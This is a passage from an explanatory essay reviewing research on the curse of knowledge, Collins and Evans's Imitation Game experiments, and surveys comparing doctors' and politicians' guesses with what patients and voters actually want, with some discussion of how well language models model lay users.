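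Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, tried to separate the three explanations. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 general-knowledge questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They went through the same questions three times. The researchers compared these estimates with the percentage of correct answers from a separate group of 100 students, who had already answered the questions without help. The real percentages ranged from 2% to 89% across questions and averaged 44%.

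| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the student answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate of how many others would know | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Average overestimate, in percentage points | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation between estimates and real percentages | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The overestimate measures calibration and the correlation measures resolution. Both got worse as the students learned, though neither changed dramatically.

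To find out why, Tullis and Feder looked at each student's experience with a question, meaning whether she got it right and how long she took. They measured how well this experience predicted what others knew, and how closely her estimates followed it. If students were failing to suppress their knowledge, their estimates should have kept following their experience after it stopped being a good guide. Instead, students relied on their experience too heavily in the first round, then reduced that reliance by more than the experience's predictive value had fallen. This is also evidence against ease of recall as the explanation, because answering speed was part of the experience they relied on less. Their estimates became noisier as their reliance fell, as one would expect if they had no better evidence to use.

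Another experiment tested suppression more directly. In it, 352 students studied some answers up to three times and others not at all. About half then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, which kept their own knowledge in mind. The rest made all their estimates first. Students who estimated first relied less on their own experience (a weight of 0.48, against 0.55 for the others), but their resolution was no better (0.47 against 0.48).

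These results favour the explanation that resolution falls because the students lose cues. Tullis and Feder say they can't determine why calibration gets worse. The more the students had studied an answer, the more they overestimated how many others would know it. This could be because they failed to suppress their own knowledge or because the answer was easy to recall.

Suppression may still matter for resolution too. In the experiment with 352 students, both groups gave their own experience more than the best weight, which was about 0.35. Those students had also learned the answers only minutes earlier, so they knew where their knowledge had come from. A dermatologist has had years to forget which facts he once had to learn, so he may find it much harder to discount them. Tullis and Feder think estimates might be more biased if people had time to forget that they learned the answers during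 the experiment.

Learning may not explain the whole loss of resolution either. In a second experiment, the students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. They learned nothing about the other half, so their own experience remained as good a guide as before, but their resolution fell by about the same amount on both halves. Estimating the same thing three times may make people careless.

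In that experiment, seeing the answers made the students better at telling hard questions from easy ones, improving resolution by roughly 0.1 on the correlation scale. An unfamiliar answer is a sign that the question is hard. But seeing the answers also worsened calibration, because the students overestimated how much people know overall. On questions whose answers they hadn't seen, their estimates were right on average to within about a point. On questions whose answers they had seen, their estimates were about 6 points too high in the first round and nearly 10 in the third. Such overestimation, like the shifted forecast in the skin quiz, is easier to correct than poor resolution.

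How accurately well-informed people predict less-informed ones depends on the kind of knowledge. Loewenstein and colleagues warn against generalizing from their own puzzles and photographs, because once people have seen the solution to such a problem, it looks obvious and they can't tell how hard it was to find. With trivia, people who know the answer can often tell that it is hard. Medicine probably contains both kinds of knowledge. The word "dermatoscope" sounds technical even to people who use one, so a doctor has some reason to suspect that a patient may not know it. "Check whether the mole has changed" sounds like common sense, so nothing about it would remind a doctor that patients may not think of it.

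### How large the effect is

A person can also misjudge what somebody else believes about a single event. In an experiment published in 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that the red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave it 34% on average, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the sister had moved the violin. Knowing where the violin was seemed to influence the first group's predictions about Vicki, who couldn't have known.

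*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven repetitions of the experiment, with 3,074 people in all. The effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers), was 0.20 across the repetitions, less than half the original 0.47. In the largest repetition, people who knew where the violin was gave the red container 22%, and people who didn't know gave it 17%.

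Even this small difference may not come from knowing where the violin is. In one of the experiments, people who knew the violin was in the purple container gave the red one high ratings, but so did people whose version of the story never mentioned the sister moving it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt conclude that the effect may be too small to matter much in everyday life. They also calculate that a study the size of the original would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect as small as theirs.

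Experiments on the curse of knowledge do not all warrant the same downward correction. In the photograph task, the difference between 30% and 58% corresponds to a d of about 0.96, nearly five times the corrected figure for the violin. Other early studies may also have produced inflated estimates. Camerer and colleagues' estimate of the bias in individual judgments rests on 32 people, too few to establish the exact size of the effect.

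Another difference between the tasks probably matters. The story tells participants everything Vicki knows about the violin, which is that she put it in the blue container and left, so they only have to reason from those facts. Students who estimate how many others will spot a missing shadow must first work out what it is like not to know about it. People seem to make a much smaller error when they have been told what the other person knows. This fits the explanation from lost cues, and it suggests that giving people this information could reduce the error.

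### What helps

Telling people to guard against the bias doesn't seem to reduce it. Tullis and Feder cite experiments in which explicit warnings failed, as did instructions to focus on the other person's perspective. They also cite a study of accounting decisions in which rewards and penalties made no difference.

Hinds tried to correct experts' predictions about beginners and also failed. According to an account by the e-learning company OpenSesame, one method was to ask the experts to recall learning the skill, and another was to give them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. The first method may have failed partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate what one knew before, which could lead experts to overestimate what they knew as beginners. Camerer and colleagues treat this bias as a form of the same error, with one's earlier self as the less-informed person.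 They cite a study in which doctors who had heard a case discussed thought that the disease had been easier to diagnose than it really was.

Feedback did not help the Chicago students, but Loewenstein and colleagues found some learning when they let 59 students choose between informed and uninformed predictors over six rounds. The informed predictors were worse, and choosing one cost ten cents. From the third round on, the students learned after each choice how many people had actually spotted the difference. The share choosing an informed predictor fell from 32% in the third round to 19% in the last. These students were learning whose predictions to trust, which may be easier than learning to predict well.

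The most promising remedy is to tell the expert what the other person knows. Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004), in *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, tested this on written computer advice, where, as with a chatbot, neither side can see the other's face. They paired 60 advanced computer science students, as experts, with 60 psychology and humanities students, as clients. The clients first took tests of their knowledge of computers and the internet. Each client then sent the expert six prepared questions, such as why a printer was printing only one part of a web page, and could write back as often as they liked.

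Some of the experts had a small panel on the screen throughout. It rated the client's general computer knowledge and internet knowledge on five-point scales, and showed how well the client understood two technical terms relevant to the question. Other experts had no panel. The rest saw a panel with ratings that the researchers had drawn at random from earlier clients' results. If the panel worked only by reminding experts that they were writing to a layperson, these false ratings should have worked as well as true ones.

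Wittwer and colleagues conclude that the panel made experts more aware of their clients' needs and also let them adapt to the individual client, but that this adaptation required valid ratings. In an earlier test, clients whose experts had a similar panel learned more than clients whose experts had none, and wrote back half as often. Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2005) also reported, in *Information about a layperson's knowledge supports experts*, that such information makes online advice more effective and efficient.

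Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008) found that underestimating what a learner knows during a conversation harms learning as much as overestimating it. So an expert who doesn't know how much a client understands can't solve the problem by assuming that every client knows very little. Similarly, a chatbot would do better to find out what the user already knows than to explain everything from the beginning.

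Without help, human experts seldom ask what their clients know. Wittwer and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which computer advisers, even when talking to clients face to face, rarely tried to find out what the clients knew and rarely checked whether they had understood. Asking would have taken a sentence or two. The bias might do more damage in practice than in the laboratory, because experts who think they already know what a client understands have no reason to ask.

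Nearly all of this work is about what people know and how well they perform, not about what they want. In the advice experiment, the researchers wrote the clients' questions, so no expert had to work out that someone who asked about a printer really needed one page in time for a meeting. The index w doesn't transfer directly to preferences, because a preference isn't a forecast of some true figure. An expert could still be biased towards his own preference. For example, a dermatologist who would want to read his own biopsy report in full might assume that his patients want the same. To measure that error, researchers would have to ask the doctor and the patients what they prefer, and then ask the doctor to predict the patients' answers.

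## Experiments in which one group answers as if it were another

Most people in those experiments were guessing about strangers. A dermatologist has talked with thousands of patients, and may have learned things about them that nobody learns from a quiz. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans study how much an outsider can learn about a group just by talking with its members. They have the outsider answer questions as if he belonged to the group, and see whether real members can tell that he doesn't.

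### What an outsider can learn from talk

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as removing a mole. People with interactional expertise are fluent in the language of a field or group because they have talked with its members for a long time, but they don't take part in what those members do. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, separates both from primary source knowledge, which an outsider gets by reading professional journals. Such a reader can't tell which papers the professionals ignore, because the professionals mostly settle that in conversation.

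Collins noticed interactional expertise in himself. He did no physics, but he spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish argued that a 40-metre prototype had already got the noise low enough, so only the extra length was still needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration as the big detectors would. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though only of a kind he considered boring hard work to fix.

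Collins and Evans make a stronger claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner. They present it as a bold conjecture and admit that it is hard to prove or disprove, because an outsider who fails may not have had enough conversation, and one who passes may have picked up some of the practice. The claim covers only individuals, since the language of tennis would presumably decay if everyone talked about the game and nobody played.

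If the hypothesis is even roughly right, how well an expert understands lay people depends much more on how much he has heard from them than on the size of the gap between them.

### How the Imitation Game works

The test is a version of the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. It has three players, who communicate by computer and don't know who the others are:

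1. The judge, who belongs to the target group, writes a question.
2. A real member of the group answers it naturally, and a pretender answers as if he were a member.
3. The judge sees both answers at once, decides which came from the pretender, explains why, and rates her confidence from 1 to 4.
4. She then asks another question, usually until she has asked six to eight.

Judges write their own questions because they know what gives outsiders away. *The Imitation Game and the nature of mixed methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) calls the players "proxy researchers" for this reason.

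A set of games yields an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) / all verdicts

Verdicts from judges who are too unsure to choose count only in the ratio's denominator. A ratio of 1 means that the judges always catch the pretender, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing. A negative ratio means that they mistake the real member for the pretender more often than they catch the pretender. Some papers report a pass rate instead, which rises as pretenders fool more judges.

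Collins took the test himself in 2006. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists compared the answers. Seven judges couldn't tell who was who, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. The ratio is therefore (0 − 2)/9, or about −0.22. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the organizers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones (such as who had supervised his PhD), and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, all of which made the test easier for him. The result shows that, within those limits, he could talk about the substance of the physics as physicists do.

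### Who passes and who doesn't

The theory predicts that colour-blind people should pass as people with normal colour vision, because they grow up surrounded by talk about red and green. People with normal colour vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss how they see, so judges should catch them when they pretend to be colour-blind. Perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for reference, is so rare that most people have hardly talked with anyone who has it, so they should fail when they claim to have it.

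*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments in which judges couldn't tell pretenders who were steeped in a group's talk from its real members, but could identify pretenders who weren't. The team then tested people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting this pattern to break down, and were surprised that it didn't. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind.

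A European grant of about €2.3 million paid for larger comparisons between 2011 and 2016, on subjects such as gender, sexuality and religion. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) lists partners in cities including Palermo, Granada, Wrocław and Uppsala. One early aim was to find out how many games it takes before the identification ratio for a single city stops changing much, which is a reason not to rely heavily on ratios from small studies. The improved game also showed that men and women can detect pretenders of the other sex more often than chance. Collins's smaller games in the 1980s had given no clear result on this. So a lifetime of conversation with a group doesn't guarantee that someone can talk exactly as its members do, though it may get most people close.

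*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes several features of the blindness experiment that make it hard to measure what an individual knows. Some judges ask harder questions than others. Some people played more than one role, but the analysis treated their results as independent. A judge who sees two answers side by side may choose correctly either because one is very good or because the other is very bad.

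They changed the game accordingly. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what they think about when crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then read these descriptions one at a time and judged each as genuine or pretended. This allows a score that separates a judge's ability to tell the difference from a general readiness to believe people:

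d′ = z(share of genuine answers judged genuine) − z(share of pretended answers judged genuine)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who accepts 80% of genuine answers and 40% of pretended ones scores about 1.1, and one who accepts 80% of both scores 0. The judges included sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around safely. Arsal and colleagues expected these specialists to do better than sighted people who rarely meet anyone blind, and concluded that immersion in a group can give outsiders some of the group's unspoken knowledge.

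### Therapists and their patients

*Understanding each other in the medical encounter* (Wehrens and Walters, 2017) describes an experiment that is probably the closest human parallel to an expert modelling the people he serves. At a Dutch centre for eating disorders, six therapists and eight patients played 12 games in one afternoon. None of the therapists had ever had an eating disorder.

| | Therapists posing as patients | Patients posing as therapists |
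|---|---|---|
| Judges | Patients | Therapists |
| Pretenders identified | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Identification ratio, counting every guess | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Judges' confidence when right | Low | Mostly high |

The therapists usually passed as patients, but the patients usually didn't pass as therapists. With only six games in each direction, a difference at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if the two groups were equally likely to be caught. The same 14 people also filled all 36 places in the games, so the results aren't fully independent.

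One judge asked how it feels to gain weight during treatment. The real patient wrote that it was terrible and made her feel dirty, fat and inferior. The therapist, answering as a patient, described it as up and down, saying she was sometimes happy to be conquering the disorder but mostly scared that the weight gain wouldn't stop. The judge decided that the real patient was the pretender, reasoning that gaining weight does feel up and down.

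In the same game, the judge asked what was frightening about going on holiday. The real patient said she feared that prettier or more confident people would make her feel like a failure. The therapist, posing as a patient, said she worried about when she would eat and whether there would be anything she could eat. The judge again identified the real patient, explaining that an eating disorder is mainly about control.

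Wehrens and Walters attribute this to the therapists' "pooled expertise". A therapist has heard many patients' stories and can describe several aspects of the illness in one answer, while a real patient reports her own experience, which may be very different from the judge's.

The therapists' understanding did have gaps. One wrote about a mirror as just a useful object, and the patients teased her about it afterwards, since for some of them looking in the mirror could affect their whole day. Therapists also struggled with a question that asked them to speak from the point of view of "your eating disorder". They weren't sure whether patients meant only the eating or something larger about who they were.

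Patients posing as therapists gave themselves away by sounding too systematic. Asked how to begin a first meeting, one listed the introductions and the procedure but didn't mention putting the client at ease. When the question was about a severely underweight client who refuses to go into hospital, the patient said they would insist on admission if necessary. The judge, a therapist, thought this was exactly the wrong thing to do, because treatment is futile if the client doesn't support it.

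The therapists had more medical knowledge than the patients and did better at representing the other group, which seems to be the reverse of the curse of knowledge. They also had much more contact with the other group. Five of the six therapists had treated eating disorders for at least 12 years, whereas a patient knows a few therapists and sees them only at work with patients. The games therefore can't show that professional knowledge helped. They suggest that it didn't interfere when the professional had spent years asking patients how they felt. A dermatologist who spends ten minutes on each mole hears much less about how patients feel.

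### Have language models had the right kind of contact?

If contact with lay people makes it easier to predict their answers, language models should do very well. During pretraining, a model processes far more lay talk than any doctor could hear in a lifetime, including posts by people who are worried about a mole but never see a doctor about it.

The theory also removes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's old objection that computers couldn't be intelligent because they have no bodies. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argues that a group's language depends on its members' bodies, but that an individual can learn it without such a body. His main example is Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth yet fluent in speech, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body,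 with a sense of front and back, so her fluency can't show what something with no body could learn. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks's account isn't a reliable source for their purpose.

Even so, Collins didn't expect his argument to apply to machines. He thought computers couldn't be intelligent because they couldn't be socialized, meaning they couldn't absorb a group's unspoken knowledge by living among its members. In 2016 he still called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream", but language models soon became fluent, and he revised his case.

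Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models come much closer to human socialization than older programs, which followed rules written by programmers. He argues that they still lack primary socialization, the stage when a small child learns at home to speak, and learns that a rattle is always called a rattle. A model starts instead with the internet, where fringe and ordinary opinions look much alike, and developers correct it afterwards with human feedback. Collins imagines a conscious newborn who can read and learns about the world only from the internet. He thinks this child wouldn't form a stable picture of the world either, so he doesn't blame the models' problems on a lack of consciousness.

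This argument is mainly about truth and morality, and it is weaker when the task is to model lay users. Anyone predicting what patients believe about moles needs to have read the mistaken posts as well as the correct ones.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, put more weight on speech. They argue that experts form new knowledge largely by talking in small closed groups, and language models don't have access to those conversations. For example, physicists dismissed a professional-looking paper on gravitational waves partly because they had never heard of its author or the journal. But lay people aren't a closed group, and they type much of their talk. On this argument, a model might well have a better command of how patients talk than of how frontier researchers do. It would still miss whatever people only say aloud, such as what a patient tells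 her sister after an appointment.

Another experiment by Collins and Thorne comes close to the question of what people want. It uses the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. Collins and Thorne added that the players were survivors of an apocalypse, and asked whether the contestant should switch.

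In April 2025, all 20 language models tested recommended that the contestant switch boxes. That is the right advice for someone who wants the car, as contestants usually do, but someone who wants a goat should keep box A. All ten people whose answers were used considered that the contestant might prefer a goat, while none of the models mentioned this possibility.

The contrast is probably less stark than ten against none. Fourteen people replied, but Collins and Thorne set aside four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they focused on disputing the original puzzle. One of the unexplained replies was a plain "yes", which is what the models had recommended. The people had also just had the original problem explained to them, so the apocalypse must have stood out. And a user who typed this question might want the standard solution. The comparison also rests on one prompt, and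 newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the prompt differently within a year or two.

They expected this because people would write about the puzzle and models would absorb the answer. They think models often come to look cleverer this way, and that "the intelligence is in the humans". They point to an earlier variant from 2023, in which the doors are glass and the contestant can see the car. ChatGPT failed it at first and later succeeded. Collins then invented another version, in which the doors are opaque and the goats defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT solved that too. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Text about glass doors doesn't contain the answer to this version, so the model had presumably learned something more general about clues to where the car is.

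Collins and Thorne don't deny that changes in architecture, scale and training can also improve models. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing new variants, keeping them unpublished and testing each generation of models on them. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a follow-up to Collins's 2024 paper, classifies 13 kinds of failure, including four in how models interact with people, and traces the failures mainly to where the models get their information.

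None of these tests is an Imitation Game, in which a patient would question another patient and a model posing as one. That would be a more direct test. The model should pass if reading what a group writes is enough to become fluent, but the patient should catch it if fluency requires growing up among people, at least when she asks about things that patients seldom write down.

### Sounding like a patient and knowing one

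Even a model that passed every time might know little about a particular patient. The score depends on whether an answer convinces the judge, and nobody checks the answer against what any individual thinks. In the game about weight gain, the therapist's answer won, but it would have been wrong as a prediction of what the patient in that game would write.

Suppose that when they go on holiday, 60 out of 100 patients mainly fear losing control and 40 mainly fear how they will look to others. A pretender who always mentions control will sound right to most judges but be wrong about 40 of the patients. He may even be more convincing than a real patient from the smaller group, as happened in the Dutch game. A system could therefore improve at the game by giving more typical answers without getting any better at predicting individuals. The same problem arises when developers use a model to simulate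 users, since convincing dialogue doesn't show that real users would behave that way.

A player can also pass by giving a stereotyped answer if the judge shares the stereotype. Wehrens and Walters raise the related problem that patients differ from one another, and add that writing skill may sway a judge. They consider both problems more serious when counting who passes than when reading the answers closely. They recommend the game mainly as a "can opener" for finding out which subjects matter to each side.

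Most of the questions are also about experience, and knowing how patients talk about weight gain doesn't tell a therapist whether a particular patient wants to hear her weight each week. Passing doesn't show that the therapist uses what he knows, either. He is told to answer as a patient would during the game, but when he answers as a therapist in his office, he may not first consider how the patient will take it, which would be disuse in an AI system.

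Researchers could adapt the game to individuals by giving the pretender some facts about one patient, asking both what the patient would choose, and scoring the pretender's answers against the patient's. Researchers already do something similar when they survey doctors to see if they can guess their own patients' wishes, but the doctors don't pretend to be the patients.

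## Surveys comparing experts' guesses with what patients and voters say

Researchers can test whether doctors know what patients want by asking doctors to guess and comparing the guesses with patients' own answers. They can do the same with politicians and voters. Unlike the Imitation Game, this design scores a guess by how well it matches people's answers, not by how convincing it is.

In a paired survey, each doctor guesses one particular patient's answer, and researchers count how often the two match. An unpaired survey compares doctors' guesses about patients in general with the answers of a separate sample of patients. Schaede, Mahlich and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Decision-Making in Patients With Prostate Cancer in Japan*, asked 103 patients how much they wanted to share in treatment decisions, and asked 127 doctors how much they thought patients wanted to. An unpaired survey like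 this one can show that doctors are wrong about patients on average, but not whether any of them misread their own patients.

Researchers also compare what doctors and patients would each choose. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews such studies. A difference in choices isn't evidence that doctors guess wrong about patients, because a doctor who would choose aggressive chemotherapy for himself may know that his patient wouldn't.

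### Preference misdiagnosis

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a report for the British health charity the King's Fund, argue that doctors take great care over diagnosing disease and very little over diagnosing what patients want. They write the right treatment, T, as a function of two diagnoses:

T = f(D_M, D_P)

D_M is the medical diagnosis, and D_P is the preference diagnosis, the doctor's inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. Mulley and colleagues call an incorrect D_P a preference misdiagnosis.

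Their example is Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. She dreads surgery, but her surgeon insists, and the mastectomy goes well. Then she talks to a friend of the same age who chose hormone therapy instead because she expected to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan regrets her operation and never mentions it again, so her surgeon has no way to learn that he made a mistake.

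To show how common such mistakes are, Mulley and colleagues report that doctors believe 71% of breast cancer patients rate keeping their breast as a top priority, while only 7% do. Doctors also believe 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rate living as long as possible as a top priority, while 59% do. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a medical journal article by the same three authors, repeats these figures.

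The figures come from a small project to design a questionnaire. *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010) reports an average of 17 patients and 21 providers per survey. A conference abstract by Lee, Levin and Sepucha (2008), in *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment*, describes what appear to be the same surveys. Breast cancer survivors and providers rated how important each goal on a list was to patients' decisions, and picked the three most important. Fourteen providers and 15 patients answered about surgery, and 27 providers and 17 patients answered about chemotherapy and hormone therapy.

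Those numbers fit the famous percentages closely: 10 of 14 is 71%, 1 of 15 is 7%, 26 of 27 is 96% and 10 of 17 is 59%. If these are the real counts, the 7% figure represents one woman.

It would also mean that the 71% figure is the share of providers (ten of 14) who put keeping the breast among the three goals that matter most, not any doctor's estimate of how many patients care most about it. If providers knew that exactly 59% of patients put long life in their top three, and that this made it one of the three most popular goals, all of them should pick it. A gap between 96% and 59% therefore needn't involve any error. The figures for keeping the breast are better evidence of error, because a well-informed provider had no reason to pick a goal that only one patient in 15 picked.

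Another claim looks too strong. Mulley and colleagues write that no doctor believed avoiding a prosthesis was important to patients considering breast reconstruction, while 35% of patients said it was. But in the abstract by Lee and colleagues, 28% of providers rated that goal as very or extremely important, so the zero probably refers only to those who put it in their top three. The gap was still wide, since 77% of patients gave it the same rating.

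The providers erred in different directions, so no simple correction could fix their guesses. They gave more weight than patients to looking natural naked (71% against 46%) and less to avoiding a prosthesis. Differences in who answered may also explain some of the disagreement. Preserving fertility was unimportant to 87% of the patients but to only 4% of the providers, perhaps because most of the survivors were past having children and the providers were thinking of younger women too.

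### When information changes what patients want

Mulley and colleagues also cite studies in which patients changed their minds about surgery once they understood the likely results.

| Condition | Chose surgery with usual information | Chose surgery when better informed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bleeding from the uterus | 48% | 38% |
| Stable chest pain from heart disease | 75% | 58% |
| Herniated disc | 47% | 32% |
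| Spinal stenosis (a narrowed spinal canal) | 29% | 39% |

The table shows that a patient's first request can be a poor guide to what she would want on reflection. Most of the heart patients wrongly believed that bypassing or opening a clogged artery would lower their risk of a heart attack. The back patients had good reason to move in opposite directions, because herniated discs usually get better without surgery and spinal stenosis usually doesn't. The table doesn't measure the doctors' accuracy, since nobody in these studies asked them to guess anything.

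A doctor needs to know what the treatments do to predict what an informed patient would choose, but medical training helps much less with predicting how the patient weighs the results.

The size of these changes is less certain than the report's tone suggests. Its most dramatic example comes from an observational study, in which the number of men who wanted prostate surgery fell by 40% after they learned that it can damage sexual function. According to a footnote, a later randomized trial found the same fall and a British one found an increase, but both were too small to be conclusive.

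### Predicting one patient's wishes

Doctors often misjudge how much a patient wants to take part in decisions. *Tailored and Integrated Web-Based Tools for Improving Psychosocial Outcomes of Cancer Patients* cites studies in which clinicians' perceptions didn't match cancer patients' wishes in about 58% of cases. It also cites a survey of women with breast cancer in which 22% wanted to decide for themselves, 44% wanted to decide with their clinician, and 34% wanted the clinician to decide.

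If those shares are typical, someone who had never met the patients and always guessed "together" would be wrong 56% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the studies may have used finer categories than these three, but it provides no evidence that meeting the patient helped.

Doctors can also be wrong about whether a patient wants any intervention. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* describes a then-unfinished study of bowel cancer screening in which physicians often predicted that patients would prefer no screening when the patients wanted it. A physician who makes this mistake may never offer the test.

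Relatives are a useful comparison because they usually know the patient well and have no medical training. In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined medical crises, and the people who would decide for them tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make them more accurate. The 68% isn't comparable with the clinicians' score, because the questions were different and random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right. But it shows that people can often mispredict the wishes of someone they have known for decades, even when they know no more medicine than she does.

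Misjudging what patients understand is closer to the curse of knowledge studied in laboratories. In 2007 Adam Kelly and Paul Haidet compared doctors' ratings of 100 patients' reading levels with the patients' test scores. The doctors overestimated the level of 54% of the Black patients and 11% of the white ones. A doctor who forgot how hard medical words are should overestimate everyone, so something else must explain the difference between the groups. Telling doctors to assume less of every patient wouldn't correct that difference.

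### Politicians and their districts

Politicians have a stronger reason than doctors to guess correctly, because voters can remove them from office. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 survey responses from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked the politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, then compared the guesses with large public surveys, including one of 56,200 people in 2014.

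The table gives the 2014 results. A negative error means that politicians guessed too low, in percentage points.

| Policy | Actual support | Average guess | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −6 | −15 |
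| Legal status for working undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −6 | −13 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | −3 | +13 |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |

Politicians of both parties thought their districts were more conservative than they actually were, with the small exception of Democrats on birth control. Republicans misjudged their districts by more on every policy. The average Republican thought a bare majority favoured same-sex marriage only when actual support in the district passed 70%.

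Much of this is poor calibration with good resolution. On any one policy, politicians' guesses rose almost in a straight line with real support in their own districts. But the whole line was too low for liberal policies and too high for conservative ones, like the shifted forecast in the skin quiz. Broockman and Skovron call this an "intercept shift". Politicians were worse at telling popular policies from unpopular ones. Their average guesses ranged only from 37% to 50%, while real support ranged from 38% to 84%.

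The pattern also appears outside the United States. Most of the 866 representatives interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland thought the public was more conservative than it was. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) found the same error among 1,865 Canadian municipal politicians, using surveys of about 94,000 citizens to estimate constituents' actual positions. On a left-right scale from 0 to 10, the politicians placed their average constituent 0.5 to 0.7 points too far right. That error is about as large as the left-right gap between Canadian men and women, and it led roughly 30% of the politicians to place their average constituent on the wrong side of the midpoint.

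But the size of the error depends on how researchers ask. In 2024 Dias and colleagues had 788 politicians estimate the average and also draw the distribution by placing 20 tokens on the scale, each standing for 5% of residents. The average error was 0.67 points for the single number and 0.19 for the mean of the tokens. Politicians who placed the tokens first also gave better single numbers afterwards, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Drawing the distribution seems to have made them think harder, and they also seem to find it difficult to summarize a varied public in one number.

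These politicians knew more about their constituents than their first answers showed. A survey that collects only one quick estimate from each expert can therefore understate what experts know. The experiment didn't include ordinary citizens, whose estimates might have improved just as much.

### Showing politicians the real figures

If politicians misread the public because they lack information, giving them that information should change what they do. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll of constituents or a few dozen phone calls from them changed how legislators voted. Those legislators evidently cared about their constituents' views but hadn't known them.

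Information about people's circumstances had less effect. The political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, but correcting them didn't really change their opinions, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), a podcast episode about his work and related research. Accurate figures only help when the expert would act on them, and a politician may support a benefit for reasons that don't depend on exactly how many people need it.

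### Assuming that the public agrees

Projection means using one's own view to guess other people's. It often produces false consensus, the belief that more people share one's view than really do. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, looked for false consensus among unelected elites such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. They asked these elites whether they supported ten policies and how much of the public did, and asked likely voters whether they supported the same policies.

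Furnas said in the podcast that elites overestimated public support by about 12 points for policies they strongly favoured, and underestimated it by about 12 points for policies they strongly opposed. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues put the study's estimate at about ten points in each direction in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, written for the Institute for Replication. The effect hardly varied by party or profession, and was no weaker among people such as law clerks, who are supposed to keep their politics out of their work.

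Some projection is perfectly reasonable, because one's own opinion is evidence about the public. Take someone who begins by treating every level of support from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After learning some people's opinions, his best estimate is

expected support = (supporters seen + 1) / (people seen + 2)

Someone who knows only his own opinion should expect 67% support when he is in favour and 33% when he is against, a gap of 33 points. Once he also knows the opinions of 100 randomly chosen people, his own should move the estimate by only about one point.

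Among elites, the gap between people strongly for a policy and people strongly against it was 20 to 25 points. The formula gives a gap that large for someone who has seen one or two opinions besides their own. Lobbyists and journalists have seen far more, so either they give their own view too much weight or the opinions they hear come mostly from people who agree with them. Furnas and LaPira tested a version of the second explanation by asking which partisan sources people trusted. They found no difference, but they didn't measure what people read or heard.

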